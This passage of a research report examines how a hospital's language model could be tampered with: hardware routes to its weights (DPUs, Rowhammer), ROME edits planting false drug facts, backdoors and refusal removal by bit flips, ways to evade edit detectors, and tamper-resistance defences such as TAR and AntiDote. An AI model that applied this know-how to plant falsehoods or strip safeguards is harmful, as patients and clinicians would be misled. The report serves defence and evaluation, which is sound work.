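CNN asked two hardware security experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, a researcher and instructor, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, called the method "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure". CNN doesn't report that either expert repeated the attack.

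Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, replied that the industry already knew about everything in the scenarios and that strong memory-access protection can block them. This is compatible with what the experts said. Eclypsium had itself shown part of the route. *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, by its researcher Lyakhov, describes taking control of an Nvidia DPU as it starts up and then using it to attack the host server's memory.

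Eclypsium has offered protection for Nvidia's AI hardware since at least May 2024, according to *Eclypsium offers protection for GenAI hardware infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2024), so customers' worry about such attacks is good for its business and bad for Nvidia's. The two companies also worked on the demonstration together, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's website.

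The public examples are single answers, and CNN does not report how often the altered model repeated the chest-pain advice or how many of its other answers changed. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that an outsider can reach a model's weights through the hardware, but it shows little about how reliably the altered model would repeat a falsehood. The tests of ROME are a better guide to that.

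The most important question seems to be how many real servers meet the preconditions. Eclypsium agrees with Nvidia that protections exist, but says their effectiveness depends on how customers configure and use them. Management controllers have a poor security record. In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in one widely used type that let a remote attacker bypass the login. Cyber Security News reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws that June. The researcher HD Moore disclosed several more in the summer of 2026. Geller (2026) also points out in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that AI systems rely on many hardware components, and that compromising any one could be enough. A hospital can remove much of this risk by keeping the management controllers on a separate network that ordinary staff computers can't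 reach.

### Flipped bits: sabotage or a false fact?

Rowhammer attacks change memory without permission to write to it. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, and very frequent access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in nearby rows until a bit flips. An attacker who can run a program on the same GPU as the model may be able to flip bits in the model's weights.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000 with error correction switched off. They attacked five image-recognition models. Flipping one bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The test has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would get 0.1%.

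One bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. The models used a 16-bit format in which five bits hold the exponent, the part that sets the size of the number. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, which makes the result far larger than everything else in the calculation. Other flips were harmless. A flip in the digits after the leading one changed a weight by about 6% at most, and accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The headline figures are the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, although about eight attempts were enough on average.

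Making a model write nonsense is sabotage, and a hospital would notice it within minutes. It can delay care, but few doctors would follow the model's advice. To plant a falsehood, an attacker has to make one answer wrong and leave the rest of the model intact. ROME does this with millions of small, coordinated changes. A Rowhammer attacker can't write chosen values across a whole matrix, because the physical chip determines which bits will flip and in which direction.

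Some bit-flip attacks are more precise. *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip* describes OneFlip, in which researchers flipped one bit of a chosen weight to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when the input contains a trigger. The model's normal accuracy did not fall. The attacker must know the weights in advance, which is easy if the hospital runs a model that anyone can download. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2025) reports removing language models' refusals with at most 25 targeted flips. Neither attack planted a chosen drug dose, but they make it unsafe to assume that flipped bits can only cause obvious damage.

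### The 2026 attacks

Later attacks produced many more flips and aimed to control the whole server. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them on the same type of card with error correction off.

| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte | What the researchers demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image-recognition models |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host server |
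| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host server |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host server |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host server, even with error correction on |

The last column matters more to a hospital than the middle one, because an attacker who gains administrator rights no longer depends on which bits happen to flip. They can use ordinary write access to run a ROME edit on the weights in memory or replace the file.

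The exposure is limited, however. GPUThor found vulnerable memory on four models of Nvidia workstation card, but no bit flips on the newer cards of the same type that it tested, or on cards with other kinds of memory, including the high-bandwidth memory common in data centres. The attack defeated error correction on one card, after about four days of preparation. The attacker also has to run their own program on the GPU. A hospital that runs a small model on an older workstation card shared with other users is probably more exposed than one with a dedicated data-centre machine.

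### Error-correcting memory, access protection and attestation

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards it can repair one flipped bit in a group and detect two, but three or more can go undetected or cause it to change the wrong bit. It uses about 6% of the card's memory, and the GPUHammer team measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% on machine learning tasks. They also found that it is off by default. Turning it on, as Nvidia recommends, stopped all the attacks in the table except GPUThor. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although Lin and colleagues warn that the counts become unreliable after a few thousand.

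Error-correcting memory does not protect against an edit made through normal software. When a program writes a new value, the memory calculates new check bits to match, so it detects no error in the false weight.

Memory-access protection is the defence Nvidia mentioned in its reply to Eclypsium. A hardware unit called an IOMMU limits which parts of memory each device can reach, so a hijacked DPU can't simply overwrite the model. Most modern servers already have one. Using it mainly takes configuration work, though it can slow data transfers in some cases. GPUThor notes that Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, commonly leaves it disabled. An IOMMU also can't stop malicious code that already runs on the server with permission to change the model, as in Stojaczyk and Tinoco's test. GPUBreach took control of the host even with the IOMMU enabled.

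Attestation is meant to prove what a machine has loaded. A protected area of the processor hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The hospital, or a customer of a cloud service, compares the signed hash with the expected one before sending any patient data. If the hash covers the model file, the comparison also shows that the server loaded the expected file, which a check of the file on disk can't show.

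Nvidia's version, confidential computing, gives one customer the entire GPU. This prevents the memory sharing that GPUHammer needs, but the customer can no longer save money by sharing the card. Someone must also update the expected hashes after every legitimate change, or the check will reject good software.

Attestation usually measures software only when it starts, so it can miss an edit that trusted code makes later. People with physical access to the machine may also be able to forge the result. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes an attack on Intel's technology that let users run data outside the protected area while presenting attestations that it was inside. This matters most when a hospital relies on someone else's machines, though a contractor in the hospital's own server room also has physical access.

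Associated Press' *Nvidia unveils security platform to stop AI agents from going rogue* (2026) describes another product, which Nvidia launched in September 2026. The product limits what AI agents may do and steps in when one behaves suspiciously. A model that gives the wrong dose but doesn't otherwise behave suspiciously breaks none of those limits.

A hospital could also check the weights in memory by hashing them just after a clean start and again every hour. The first hash has to come from memory because the server may rearrange or compress the weights as it loads them. An intruder with administrator rights could interfere with the checking program, or make an edit and undo it between checks. Even after a restart from a verified file, an attacker who still controls the DPU can put the edit back in less than a minute.

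## Can an edit be found and undone from the weights alone?

A hospital with a clean copy of the original weights can find a ROME edit and undo it with a few lines of code. Comparing the two sets of weights shows where they differ and by how much, which a hash can't do. Researchers have removed many edits in experiments without a clean copy, but the results vary with the model and the editing method, and the test facts were about subjects such as geography and sport.

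### Subtracting the clean copy

The investigator subtracts each matrix in the clean copy from the matching matrix in the suspect file. If nobody has changed a matrix, the result is all zeros. In the two-dimensional insulin example, the difference *D* has the rows (−2, 0) and (3, 0).

A singular value decomposition then splits *D* into rank-one pieces:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The *u*'s are vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and so are the *v*'s. The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. Each one is the factor by which *D* stretches an input that points along the matching *v*.

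The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of DᵀD. Here DᵀD has the rows (13, 0) and (0, 0), so the singular values are √13, or about 3.61, and 0. Only one is above zero, so *D* has rank one, as a ROME edit should. In Llama-3-8B the difference would have 4,096 singular values, one of them large and the rest close to zero. (They wouldn't be exactly zero, because the file stores rounded numbers.)

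The vectors also contain clues about what was edited. In the example, *v*₁ is (1, 0), which is the key for insulin, and *u*₁ points from the old output towards the false one. In a real edit, *v*₁ points along C⁻¹k, so multiplying it by *C* gives the direction of the key. An investigator could estimate *C* from ordinary text, compute the keys for a list of drug names, and see which key matches that direction. Copying the clean matrix back into the file removes the edit.

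This comparison may also work on a quantised model. Rounding changes a matrix slightly in every direction, while ROME makes its whole change in one direction, so a strong edit should still stand out.

### How later fine-tuning hides an edit

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes the edited model, which adds a matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 2). The total difference from the clean copy then has rows (−2, 3) and (3, 2), and both its singular values are 3.61. The edit is still there, but the singular values can't be used to distinguish it from the fine-tuning.

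Real fine-tuning wouldn't match an edit so neatly, but full fine-tuning can change a matrix in thousands of directions, and if some of those changes are larger than the edit, the edit no longer stands out. A merged LoRA adapter of rank 64 hides an edit less well, because the adapter and a rank-one edit together produce a difference with at most 65 nonzero singular values.

Comparing activations instead of weights has a similar problem. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations further than editing did, and in a more consistent direction. A hospital that compared a medical model's activations with its base model's would therefore mostly see the effects of the medical training.

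The vendor's description of that training doesn't rule out an edit either. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that model hubs don't check whether an uploaded model results only from the fine-tuning its uploader describes. Someone could make a real improvement to a model, add one edit, and publish both changes as an upgrade.

Fine-tuning can also weaken the edit. Cheng and colleagues edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and an older method, MEND, then fine-tuned them on general reasoning questions. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B's success rate on the edited facts fell from 86.0% to 76.3% with LoRA and to 22.7% with full fine-tuning. GPT-J's rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.0% with full fine-tuning. Han and colleagues' claim that a falsehood in a base model carries over into its descendants is therefore right for some models but much too strong for others.

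ROME edits seem fragile too. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that facts inserted into GPT-2 XL with ROME or MEMIT survived fine-tuning less often than facts the model had learned in its original training.

### Reading the inserted answer from the matrix

When subtraction isn't possible, an investigator has to look for traces of the edit in the suspect matrix. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built EditScope, a tool designed to identify the answer an attacker inserted.

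Researchers trained a model on 600 edited matrices, each containing one false fact whose inserted answer they knew. The text input was always the same five made-up tokens, so it contained no hint of the answer. For each example, they placed an edited matrix in the model, kept it fixed, and adjusted the other weights in the same layer to make the inserted answer more likely. After training, the model could produce the inserted answer from an edited matrix it had never seen.

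The training facts covered 20 relations, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. This table gives EditScope's accuracy on new ROME edits from those relations and from 11 others not used in training.

| Model | Relations seen in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |

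These results show that a ROME edit leaves a readable trace, but EditScope is less practical than they suggest. The 600 training matrices are all edits of the model's original matrix, so whoever makes them must have the original and could just subtract it from the suspect one. A hospital without the original could make 600 edits to the suspect model instead, but every training matrix would contain the attacker's edit as well as a new one, and Youssef and colleagues didn't test that.

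EditScope also finds only part of the fact. If it returned "hypoglycemia", the hospital would still have to work out which drug the attacker had linked to it. A separate classifier predicts the relation from the matrix. On Llama-3-8B it was right 92.4% of the time when choosing between two relations, but only 26.6% with 30. Guessing among the 30 would be right about 3.6% of the time.

### Undoing an edit by removing the largest components

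Youssef and colleagues' repair method needs neither a clean copy nor any training. An edit has to be strong to override what the model learned, so it should appear among the largest rank-one pieces of the edited matrix. The method decomposes the matrix, discards the *k* pieces with the largest singular values, and puts the rest back into the model:

W_repaired = σₖ₊₁uₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ᵀ + σₖ₊₂uₖ₊₂vₖ₊₂ᵀ + …

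Removing a piece always discards some legitimate content as well. In the two-dimensional example, the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (3, 1) and singular values of about 3.16 and 0, so removing the largest piece would leave only zeros. The matrix in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 pieces, so removing 15 of them discards far less of it.

How closely the top pieces match the edit depends on the model. Youssef and colleagues compared the directions of the rows in the ROME update with those in each piece, using a measure that is 1 when two directions match. The largest piece scored 0.98 in GPT2-XL and 0.77 in GPT-J. In Llama-3-8B it scored only 0.20, and the next three pieces scored between 0.25 and 0.37, so the edit was spread over several pieces.

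The repair was tested on 310 ROME edits for each model. Recovery means that the repaired model's next token matched the unedited model's.

| Model | Pieces removed for best result | Original answer recovered | False answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

A hospital couldn't find the best *k* this way, because it wouldn't know the original answers. This hardly matters for ROME, since removing 15 pieces came within about 1.3 percentage points of the best result on all four models. Whether the repair restores the original answer matters more. On Llama-3-8B, 13.5% of prompts still produced an answer after the repair whose first token matched neither the original nor the falsehood.

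Matching one token is also a lenient test. In a related experiment with AlphaEdit, for example, the original GPT2-XL wrote that a person died at "the age of 84" and the repaired model wrote "the age of 87". This counts as a recovery because both continuations begin with "the", and the same scoring could miss a changed drug dose.

Mao and colleagues describe parameter edits as difficult to revert without the original model. Given Youssef and colleagues' results, that seems too strong, at least for ROME edits. Mao and colleagues tested reversal only on falsehoods placed in the prompt, so their experiments don't contradict those results.

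### What the repair costs

Youssef and colleagues measured how the repair affected general ability using six language tasks, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama-3-8B models repaired by removing 15 pieces did about as well as the edited models, and their scores varied less.

That comparison leaves out the unedited model, so it can't measure the combined damage from the edit and the repair. That damage is probably small on broad tests, but the repair, like an edit, could damage a few facts about one drug without lowering those scores.

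They also compared the repaired and original models' next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence fell from 11.57 after editing to 0.22 after repair for GPT-J, and from 8.99 to 1.53 for Qwen2.5-7B. They measured this on the same prompts whose answers they had edited, so the drop is evidence that the repair undoes the edit, but not that other answers stayed intact.

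The repair also works on edits made with other methods and on many edits at once, though less well on some models. The table gives the best recovery rates for one edit, for 1,000 edits made together, and for 1,000 made in ten successive batches.

| Editing method and model | One edit | 1,000 together | Ten batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 75% | 67% | Not tested |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 47% | 49% |
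| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 64% | 63% | 62% |

These recoveries required removing many more pieces. To undo one AlphaEdit edit in Llama-3-8B, Youssef and colleagues removed 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half the total. The six-task test removed only 15 pieces from one matrix, so its results can't be assumed to hold for removals this large. The best *k* also ranged from 33 to more than 2,000 across these tests, and a hospital would have little basis for choosing a value.

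Further fine-tuning can also remove an edit without the original model. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the edited layers removed edits effectively but modestly reduced performance on the new task. Training only the other layers also removed more edits than training the whole model, which is useful to a hospital that doesn't know where the edit is. Neither approach guarantees that the model will return to the correct medical answer.

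### Finding out whether a matrix has been edited

A hospital needs some reason to suspect a model before repairing it. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces from edited and unedited matrices, had the models continue 100 Wikipedia passages with each version, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J averaged 2.46 different continuations per passage with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8B, at 1.84 against 1.36. The researchers didn't turn these averages into a test with a known rate of false alarms.

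ROME edits also made the rows of the edited matrix noticeably more alike in the GPT models, but not in Llama-3-8B. Every row of a ROME update is a multiple of the same vector. In the GPT models, more than 80% of these multiples had the same sign, so the edit pulled most rows in one direction. The average similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold in some GPT2-XL edits. In Llama-3-8B, about equal numbers of multiples were positive and negative, so their effects cancelled out, and a hospital that checked only for row similarity would miss such an edit in a Llama model.

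### Detectors that look at the model's answers

Other detectors examine how the model responds to a given question. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, used the activations in the last block and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities as evidence. Edits made with ROME tend to give the false answer an unusually high probability, and a simple classifier can learn to recognise this from about 100 examples.

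The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of edits it catches). Guessing scores about 50%. These are the results on GPT-J for two sets of general facts.

| Editing method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% |

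MEND and MALMEN use a second network to calculate the weight changes. MALMEN raises the probability of the false answer only slightly, and MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited answers, so edited and unedited answers are harder to tell apart.

For ROME, the classifier also worked on models it hadn't trained on. After training on an edited GPT2-XL, it scored 95% on an instruction-tuned version of the same model, so a hospital could create its own training examples by editing the public base model. Switching to a different set of facts lowered the scores for ROME to between 82.7% and 90.8%, and those for MALMEN to as low as 6.8%.

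All these tests assumed the defender knew which editing method the attacker had used. Mao and colleagues trained similar detectors on GPT2-XL and also detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy. They concluded that such detectors need training for each method and work poorly on methods they weren't trained on, though their discussion gives no score for that case. The earlier paper left edits made by fine-tuning for future work, so little can be inferred from its results about the malicious fine-tunes that Yang, Jin and colleagues made.

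False alarms are a bigger obstacle in practice. On CounterFact, the detector for ROME edits to GPT-J had a precision of 91.2% and a recall of 90.2%. If half the test facts were edited, as in the training set, it wrongly flagged about 8.7% of the unedited ones. At those rates, a hospital that checked 10,000 drug facts when only one had been edited could expect about 870 false alarms and a 90% chance of catching the edit. The detector would shorten the list for a pharmacist to review, but an alarm alone would be very weak evidence of tampering.

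### Why clinical facts may be harder

Youssef and colleagues test encyclopaedic facts, such as an athlete's sport, the twin city of Lyon and the river that the Havel flows into. Many of EditScope's "new" relations have the same kinds of answers as the training relations, such as cities, countries and companies. An inserted drug interaction or treatment recommendation would differ much more from the training relations.

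Medical answers can also be longer and differ in only one part. EditScope's printed training objective covers a single next token, and "hypoglycemia" and "hypotension" can both begin with the token "hypo". A tool that recovered only that token couldn't distinguish a false claim about blood sugar from one about blood pressure. For detectors that use probabilities, high confidence in an answer about a common drug would be weaker evidence of an edit, because an unedited model may already be very confident about that drug.

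Detecting an edit doesn't show whether it is malicious. If a vendor made the edit to match a new guideline, removing the largest pieces could restore the outdated advice. Even a perfect repair only brings back the original model's answer, which may have been wrong. Someone with medical knowledge still has to check the answer.

### An attacker who knows the detector

Youssef and colleagues did not test an attacker who tried to evade their tools, but their results on AlphaEdit suggest that evasion could be easy. EditScope identified the inserted answer in only 1.9% of AlphaEdit edits to GPT2-XL and 2.8% of those to Llama-3-8B, even though AlphaEdit was not designed to hide edits. The researchers think EditScope fails because AlphaEdit makes the false answer less dominant in the weights than ROME does.

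An attacker could aim for the same effect with ROME by stopping the search for the value earlier, when the false answer is likely enough to appear but not overwhelmingly likely. They could also train their own copy of a published detector and adjust the edit until the copy no longer flags it. The high scores for ROME are therefore best read as detection rates for an attacker who uses standard software and doesn't try to hide the edit.

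However, edits that evade detection may be easier for later training to erase, as AlphaEdit's were. When Cheng and colleagues made 100 edits to Llama-2-7B and then applied LoRA fine-tuning, the edits' success rate fell by 9.7 percentage points for MEMIT and 35.4 for AlphaEdit. An attacker who plants a well-hidden edit in a base model may therefore lose it when a vendor trains the medical version.

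## Can adversarial training make a model resist parameter changes?

Hashes and repair methods deal with a harmful change after someone has made it. Some researchers instead try to make models tamper-resistant by training them so that harmful changes to the weights fail. They have mostly tried to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests, and an attacker can usually get past the protection by varying the attack. Nobody seems to have tested a tamper-resistant model against an edit that plants a false fact.

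### Training against prompts, activations and weights

Adversarial training means training a model on simulated attacks so that real attacks work less well. Methods differ in what the simulated attacker can change.

| The simulated attacker changes | Attack it prepares the model for | Protection against an edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Wording designed to draw out harmful replies | None directly |
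| The activations | Interference with the vectors inside a running model | Perhaps some, if the edit is small |
| The weights | Harmful fine-tuning | Unknown for factual edits |

Training on hostile prompts teaches a model to answer them safely, but an attacker can overwrite the weights that store this behaviour. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that such safeguards resist many hostile prompts but fail after a handful of fine-tuning steps. A factual edit doesn't need to overwrite the safeguards, because it can cause harm in response to innocent prompts. When a doctor asks for the maximum dose of acetaminophen, for example, the model has no reason to refuse.

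Activation-level training adds a small vector, chosen to make the reply as harmful as possible, to the activations partway through the model and trains the model to reply safely anyway. A ROME edit also changes the activations, because it adds v_adv − Wk to the edited matrix's output when the matrix receives the key for insulin. But the training covers only changes up to a chosen size, and an attacker can make that addition as large as the false answer requires. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained this way and found no clear gain in resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

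### A game between an attacker and a defender

Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), an early method of weight-level training for large language models. They start with a model that has ordinary safeguards and repeat these steps:

1. A simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data.
2. The training program measures how harmful the attacked copy has become.
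3. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less harm.
4. In the same update, it keeps the original model's ordinary answers and activations close to what they were.

Written as an objective, the defender looks for weights θ that

minimise λ₁ E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over different attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked copy behaves harmfully, L_retain is high when the unattacked model has lost ordinary ability, and the two λs set how much each loss counts. Without L_retain, the defender could resist every attack by replacing the weights with random numbers, but this would make the model useless.

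Doing step 3 exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out how each original weight affects the result of a whole fine-tuning run. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and applying the correction measured on the attacked copy directly to the original.

The choice of L_TR also matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for raising the attacker's error, it learned to make the error rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then fall again. For dangerous knowledge about weapons, they switched to rewarding uncertainty about the next token, which hindered the simulated attacker throughout the attack. They reported that TAR withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps in a test with up to 26 attacks, but they considered only attackers who fine-tune.

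### AntiDote: a network that writes harmful adapters

Running a simulated fine-tune inside every training step is slow. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, AAAI 2026) replaces the simulation with a second network that generates harmful LoRA adapters directly. This network takes the defending model's activations on a harmful request as input and outputs the two thin matrices that make up an adapter, so its attacks change as the defence improves.

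The two sides take turns. During the attacker's turn, the defending model stays fixed while the second network learns to write adapters that make it prefer harmful replies. During the defender's turn, the second network stays fixed, and the model trains with the harmful adapters applied. It tries to lower

L_safe = −log σ(log P(safe reply) − log P(harmful reply)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and both probabilities come from the attacked model. If that model finds the safe reply about 7.4 times as likely as the harmful one, the loss is 0.13. If the odds are reversed, it is 2.13.

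To preserve ordinary ability, the program removes the harmful adapter and measures two more losses on the clean model. L_CE is high when the model assigns low probability to good answers to ordinary questions, and L_KL is high when its predictions differ from those of the original model. The defender minimises L_safe + 0.8 L_CE + 0.3 L_KL.

Sanyal and colleagues applied this to ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on data that was 20% harmful and 80% harmless, and used a classifier to count unsafe replies. The table compares AntiDote with ordinary safety training, TAR and Booster, an earlier defence that limits the effect of a harmful training step.

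| Model | Ordinary training | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% | 28.5% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Aya Expanse-8B | 39.4% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2% | 33.0% | 13.5% | 9.8% |
| Average of all ten | 38.6% | 29.0% | 9.6% | 7.4% |

AntiDote had the lowest rate on every model except Aya Expanse. It also did well against most of a wider set of 52 attacks, which included hostile prompts, manipulated activations and changes to the weights. Booster and TAR did slightly better when the attacker framed a request as hypothetical or surrounded it with harmless instructions.

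Sanyal and colleagues report very little loss of usefulness. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks was 66.4% with AntiDote and 66.2% with ordinary training. However, they measured this after fine-tuning the models on each benchmark, which may have repaired some of the damage. A hospital that runs the model as released would need to know how accurately it answers medical questions without that extra training.

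### What happened when other people attacked the defences

Booster came close to AntiDote in that comparison but failed a harder test. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, by no more than 10%. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. Averaged over the malicious attacks, Booster's score was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues did not test AntiDote, so the evidence for it still comes from its developers' own, milder attack.

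TAR did only a little better. The worst attack scored 0.76 on the version its developers released, compared with 0.88 on the undefended model. But even before any attack, the released version got only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model got about 45%. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The small gain in resistance would not justify this loss in a hospital. When Hossain and colleagues trained their own TAR models, average harmfulness fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not fall on two other models.

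Size didn't help either. After harmful LoRA training, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.83.

The defences worked better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but it only cut the score on Llama-3-8B to 0.41. Weight-level training might therefore help against a technician who slips a few false records into a hospital's training data. This is a guess, because the test measured compliance with harmful requests, and false medical records may have a different effect.

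Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, suggest that the defences do so much better in their developers' own tests because they overfit to the attacker they trained against. They tested four related methods, mostly on models that generate or classify images, and separately varied the attacker's data, the fine-tuning settings and the starting weights. Each kind of change substantially weakened the protection. In many cases the protected model relearned the harmful skill nearly as well as an unprotected one. AntiDote's attacker adapts during training, which may reduce this overfitting, but it only produces LoRA adapters.

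### A medical model that logs changes to its weights

Hai, Nirzhor and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Biosecurity in Tamper-Resistant Large Language Models With Quantum Gradient Descent*, combine adversarial training with a log of parameter changes in a healthcare model. They alternate between training a LLaMA model on hospital records from MIMIC and simulating an attacker who retrains it on dangerous advice, including slightly altered drug doses. Meanwhile, an ordinary computer simulates a quantum circuit that represents some of the weights. The program logs the resulting pattern, and if the pattern suddenly changes, it raises an alarm and can restore an earlier version of the model.

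The idea is relevant, since few other defences train against false doses at all. The evidence is poor. Hai and colleagues report these refusal rates after three simulated attacks:

| Attack | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 40% | 19% |
| LoRA adapter | 35% | 18% |
| Small changes to a few weights | 38% | 21% |

According to the printed figures, the defence roughly halved the share of requests that the model refused. Hai and colleagues interpret the high refusal rates on the left as a sign that the attacks succeeded, but a model that refuses more should give dangerous advice less often, and elsewhere in the paper they treat a higher refusal rate as extra caution. The columns may be mislabelled, but a reader can't tell. None of the figures measures whether the model's doses stayed correct.

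The quantum part doesn't add much either. The printed formula for the gradient,

(L(θᵢ + s) − L(θᵢ − s)) / 2s,

is the standard way to estimate a slope on any computer. Using it for every weight in a model with 7 billion parameters would take 14 billion evaluations per training step. Hai and colleagues encode only some of the weights, but don't specify which ones, so it is unclear whether the log would cover the matrix that an attacker edits. The abstract also claims tests on eICU, a second hospital database, and greater sensitivity than two other defences, but the results include no figures for these.

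Accuracy on the MIMIC tasks fell only slightly, from 89.1% to 88.3%. But the log records the defender's own training run, so it would miss edits that someone makes to the finished file. A hospital could compare the file with the log later, but if it has a trusted record of the weights, a hash can detect changes without false alarms. Hai and colleagues argue that cryptographic signatures may miss subtle changes to the weights, but this is wrong for a signature that covers the whole file.

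### Safety grafting

Medical fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026) developed safety grafting, a method for restoring refusals in medical models that handle both images and text. It treats all of a model's weights as one long vector and has four steps.

1. Subtract the base model from the medical model to get a medical vector, v_m = θ_med − θ_base.
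2. Make a deliberately unsafe copy of the base model and subtract it from the base model to get a safety vector, v_s = θ_base − θ_unsafe.
3. Remove the part of the safety vector that points along the medical one: v_s′ = v_s − (v_s·v_m / ‖v_m‖²) v_m.
4. Scale both vectors to length 1 and build a new model, θ_base + αv_s′ + βv_m. A search program tries many values of α and β and looks for the best combination of safety and medical accuracy.

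Zhao and colleagues tested this on two medical models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Test | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to harmful medical requests | 60.2% → 88.0% | 48.0% → 98.0% |
| The same, with the request written in an image | 34.7% → 78.9% | 39.3% → 99.8% |
| Accuracy on US medical exam questions | 63.5% → 62.2% | 53.3% → 53.1% |
| Accuracy on questions about radiology images | 67.4% → 66.3% | 65.2% → 62.8% |

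An earlier method that added a safety vector without this search made Lingshu even safer, but its accuracy on Chinese medical exam questions fell from 75.1% to 32.1%. A finer version of grafting, with a separate α and β for each layer, also raised safety further but lowered Lingshu's accuracy on the radiology images to 58.1%. Making the two vectors perpendicular therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can be made safer without losing medical skill.

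Grafting repairs an accidental loss of refusals, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test it on tampered weights in their main experiments. Grafting could even pass on a malicious edit. If someone had edited the medical model to give a false dose, the medical vector would contain that change, and step 4 would add it to the new model. Step 3 wouldn't remove the change, because that step alters only the safety vector.

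### The missing test

The nine attacks in *TamperBench* are various kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on the activations, so none is a factual edit. Sanyal and colleagues don't include a factual edit among the attacks they describe in their main text either. Their score counts unsafe replies to harmful requests, so it wouldn't count a wrong dose given in reply to an ordinary question.

In research on malicious editing, *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) found no defence designed specifically for editing attacks, and Mao and colleagues later tested only detection and reversal, not adversarial training. In the closest experiment, reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav weakened the refusals of models hardened with TAR and another defence. They did this with a calculated change to the weights,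 without fine-tuning, but did not try to plant a fact.

### What the edit formula rules out

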